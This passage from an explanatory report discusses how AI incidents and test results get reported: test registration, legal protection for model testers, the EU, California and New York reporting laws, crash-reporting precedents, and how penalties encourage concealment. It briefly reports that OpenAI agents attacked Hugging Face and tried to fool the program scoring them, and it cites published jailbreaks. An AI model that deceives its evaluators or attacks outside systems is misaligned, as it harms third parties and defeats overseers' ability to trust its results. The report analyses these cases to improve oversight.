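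Registration makes a developer's failure to publish a score more informative. In the earlier example, developers whose models scored 30 and 10 could withhold their scores and be mistaken for developers who had not run the test. If a public register showed that they had run it, each would do better to publish its score than to let evaluators assume the worst. But a developer could try ten tests privately and then register only the three that its model passed. An evaluator can make this harder by choosing the test or by keeping the questions secret until the developer has registered.

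Legal protection helps people who test models without the developer's invitation. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. Testers may still be sued by the company or lose access to the model, and it is unclear how much testing for harmful answers counts as security research. A developer that promises not to take action against good-faith testers could ask them in return to log every attempt, as some competitions do. Without those logs, better legal protection will lead to more published jailbreaks without showing how often attacks fail.

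Several reporting channels usually reveal more incidents than a single channel. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examined nine American industries and found that different people often know about different incidents. In one emergency department, staff reported most of the new incidents, but patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers identified others. Information about pesticide incidents comes from farm workers, poison control centres, doctors and laboratories, among others. Similarly, an AI failure may be visible to the developer, to the business that uses the model, or only to the person it harms.

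### Reporting laws in Europe, California and New York

In July 2025, Wei and Heim found only two jurisdictions with compulsory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, China and the European Union. California and New York have since passed their own laws.

| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | No duty to publish reports |
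| EU AI Act, Article 55, for the most powerful general-purpose models | The same serious incidents, with possible remedies | "Without undue delay" | No duty to publish reports |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | A yearly anonymised summary, starting in 2027 |
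| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours | Annual reports from a new state office |

Under Article 73, "high-risk" covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in 2025 to postpone them. Article 55 covers models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A voluntary code of practice sets the reporting deadlines for Article 55, which are two days for harm to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and 15 for most other harms.

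California sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Members of the public can also report incidents to the state, but the reports are exempt from public-records requests. New York's law is due to take effect in January 2027, and neither state was due to publish incident figures by the end of 2026.

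The Hugging Face break-in shows that whether an incident must be reported can depend on the law's wording. Nobody was hurt, so California would probably require a report only under its provision on deception, which excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it. The agents did try to fool the program that scored them, and the exclusion may not apply because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking. But the deception must also show a materially greater catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does. A developer that reads the law narrowly could conclude in good faith that it has nothing to report.

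The deadlines also depend on detection, so a company that never discovers its role in an incident does not have to report it. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face nine days before OpenAI realised they were responsible.

### Crash reporting as a worked case

The American crash-reporting order described earlier gives some idea of what AI developers' reports will look like. It covers both driver assistance and automated driving, where the system does all the driving. Carmakers originally had one day to report a serious crash and had to send an update after ten days. Since June 2025 they have had five days to report and no longer have to send the update.

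The amendments also changed which crashes must be reported. They exempted driver-assistance crashes that only involved a tow. For automated driving, operators used to include every minor crash in a monthly report, but now they can leave out those with less than about $1,000 of damage. An analyst comparing driver-assistance crashes before and after the change can remove the earlier ones that only involved a tow, because the old reports recorded injuries and airbag deployments. The $1,000 limit is harder to apply to old data because those reports did not have to state the cost of repairs.

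Even under a strict reporting rule, carmakers can report only the driver-assistance crashes they detect. This probably explains part of the gap in reported crashes between Tesla and other carmakers. A company that runs its own driverless taxis collects data from every car and knows how far each one travels, so its crash rate is easier to trust than a driver-assistance rate, as long as it reports fully.

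Some companies have left important details out of their reports to regulators. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise reported the crash on time but left out the dragging, and later agreed to pay $1.5 million to settle with the regulator. A count of crashes would still have been correct, but anyone using Cruise's description to study how the car behaved would have missed the dragging, which was the most important part.

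Reports can also arrive late. In August 2025 the regulator opened an inquiry into Tesla because many of its reports had come in several months or more after the crashes. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Late reports make the most recent months look safer than they were. An evaluator can leave out those months, or check how much the crash counts for earlier months rose after the regulator first published them.

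Companies may also ask the regulator to withhold three items as confidential business information: the software version, whether the system was being used where its maker intended, and the description of the crash. Tesla had the descriptions of its 2025 robotaxi crashes in Austin withheld, while Waymo's descriptions were public. Readers could count both companies' crashes, but they could judge whether another driver had run into a stationary car only from Waymo's reports, so the two counts should not be compared as measures of fault.

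### How penalties affect reporting

Penalizing failures gives companies a reason to hide them as well as prevent them. Suppose a company has 100 failures a year and reports half of them. After a large increase in fines, it has 80 failures and reports a quarter of them. Actual failures have fallen by 20%, but reported failures have fallen by 60%, from 50 to 20.

Whether a company gains by hiding a failure depends on the chance of discovery. Let F be what a reported failure costs it in fines, lawsuits and lost sales, G the extra penalty for concealment, and q the chance that somebody discovers a hidden failure. If a discovered failure costs F + G, reporting is cheaper when

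F < q(F + G)

With a 10% chance of discovery, G must be more than nine times F. If audits raise that chance to 50%, G only has to exceed F. Better audits can therefore improve the reporting of failures that auditors never see.

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report. If concealment had a 10% chance of being discovered and no other consequences, reporting would save the company money only if it cost less than about $111,000. New York can charge up to $3 million for repeat violations, which raises that figure to about $333,000. A single lawsuit could easily cost more than either amount. A company that conceals information can also lose its reputation or its right to operate. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, partly because it found that the company had misrepresented safety information. The suspension did Cruise far more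 damage than the $1.5 million it later paid.

The formula also assumes that a company knows about its failures. A reporting law therefore works better if it sets a minimum standard for monitoring, so that the company can't avoid reporting failures by not looking for them.

Wei and Heim found that few systems are designed both to help people learn from accidents and to punish those responsible, because the two goals require different rules. They suggest separate systems, so a company might report confidentially to a body that only studies incidents, while members of the public report to a regulator that can investigate and issue fines.

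Aviation has had a confidential reporting system since the 1970s. American pilots, controllers and mechanics can send reports to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which does have that power, normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver, which does not cover crimes or accidents, encourages people to report mistakes that nobody else might have discovered.

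Pilots who report their mistakes to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System can avoid some penalties, so a pilot who thinks a controller noticed an error has more reason to file a report than one who thinks nobody did. NASA warns that readers can't use the number of reports on a subject to infer how common the problem is. The reports provide a minimum count at most, and NASA does not check that each account is accurate. A similar scheme for AI companies' employees would probably reveal many new kinds of failure, but a rise in reports could mean only that staff had come to trust the scheme.

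Voluntary reports can be used to estimate how often events happen if someone measures how many go unreported. Wei and Heim describe a study that estimated that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife had reached the FAA's reporting systems. With a share that high, weighting the recorded number to account for unreported collisions gives a reasonable total. Most reports came through one channel, but at least ten others contributed, and air traffic staff supplied 7%.
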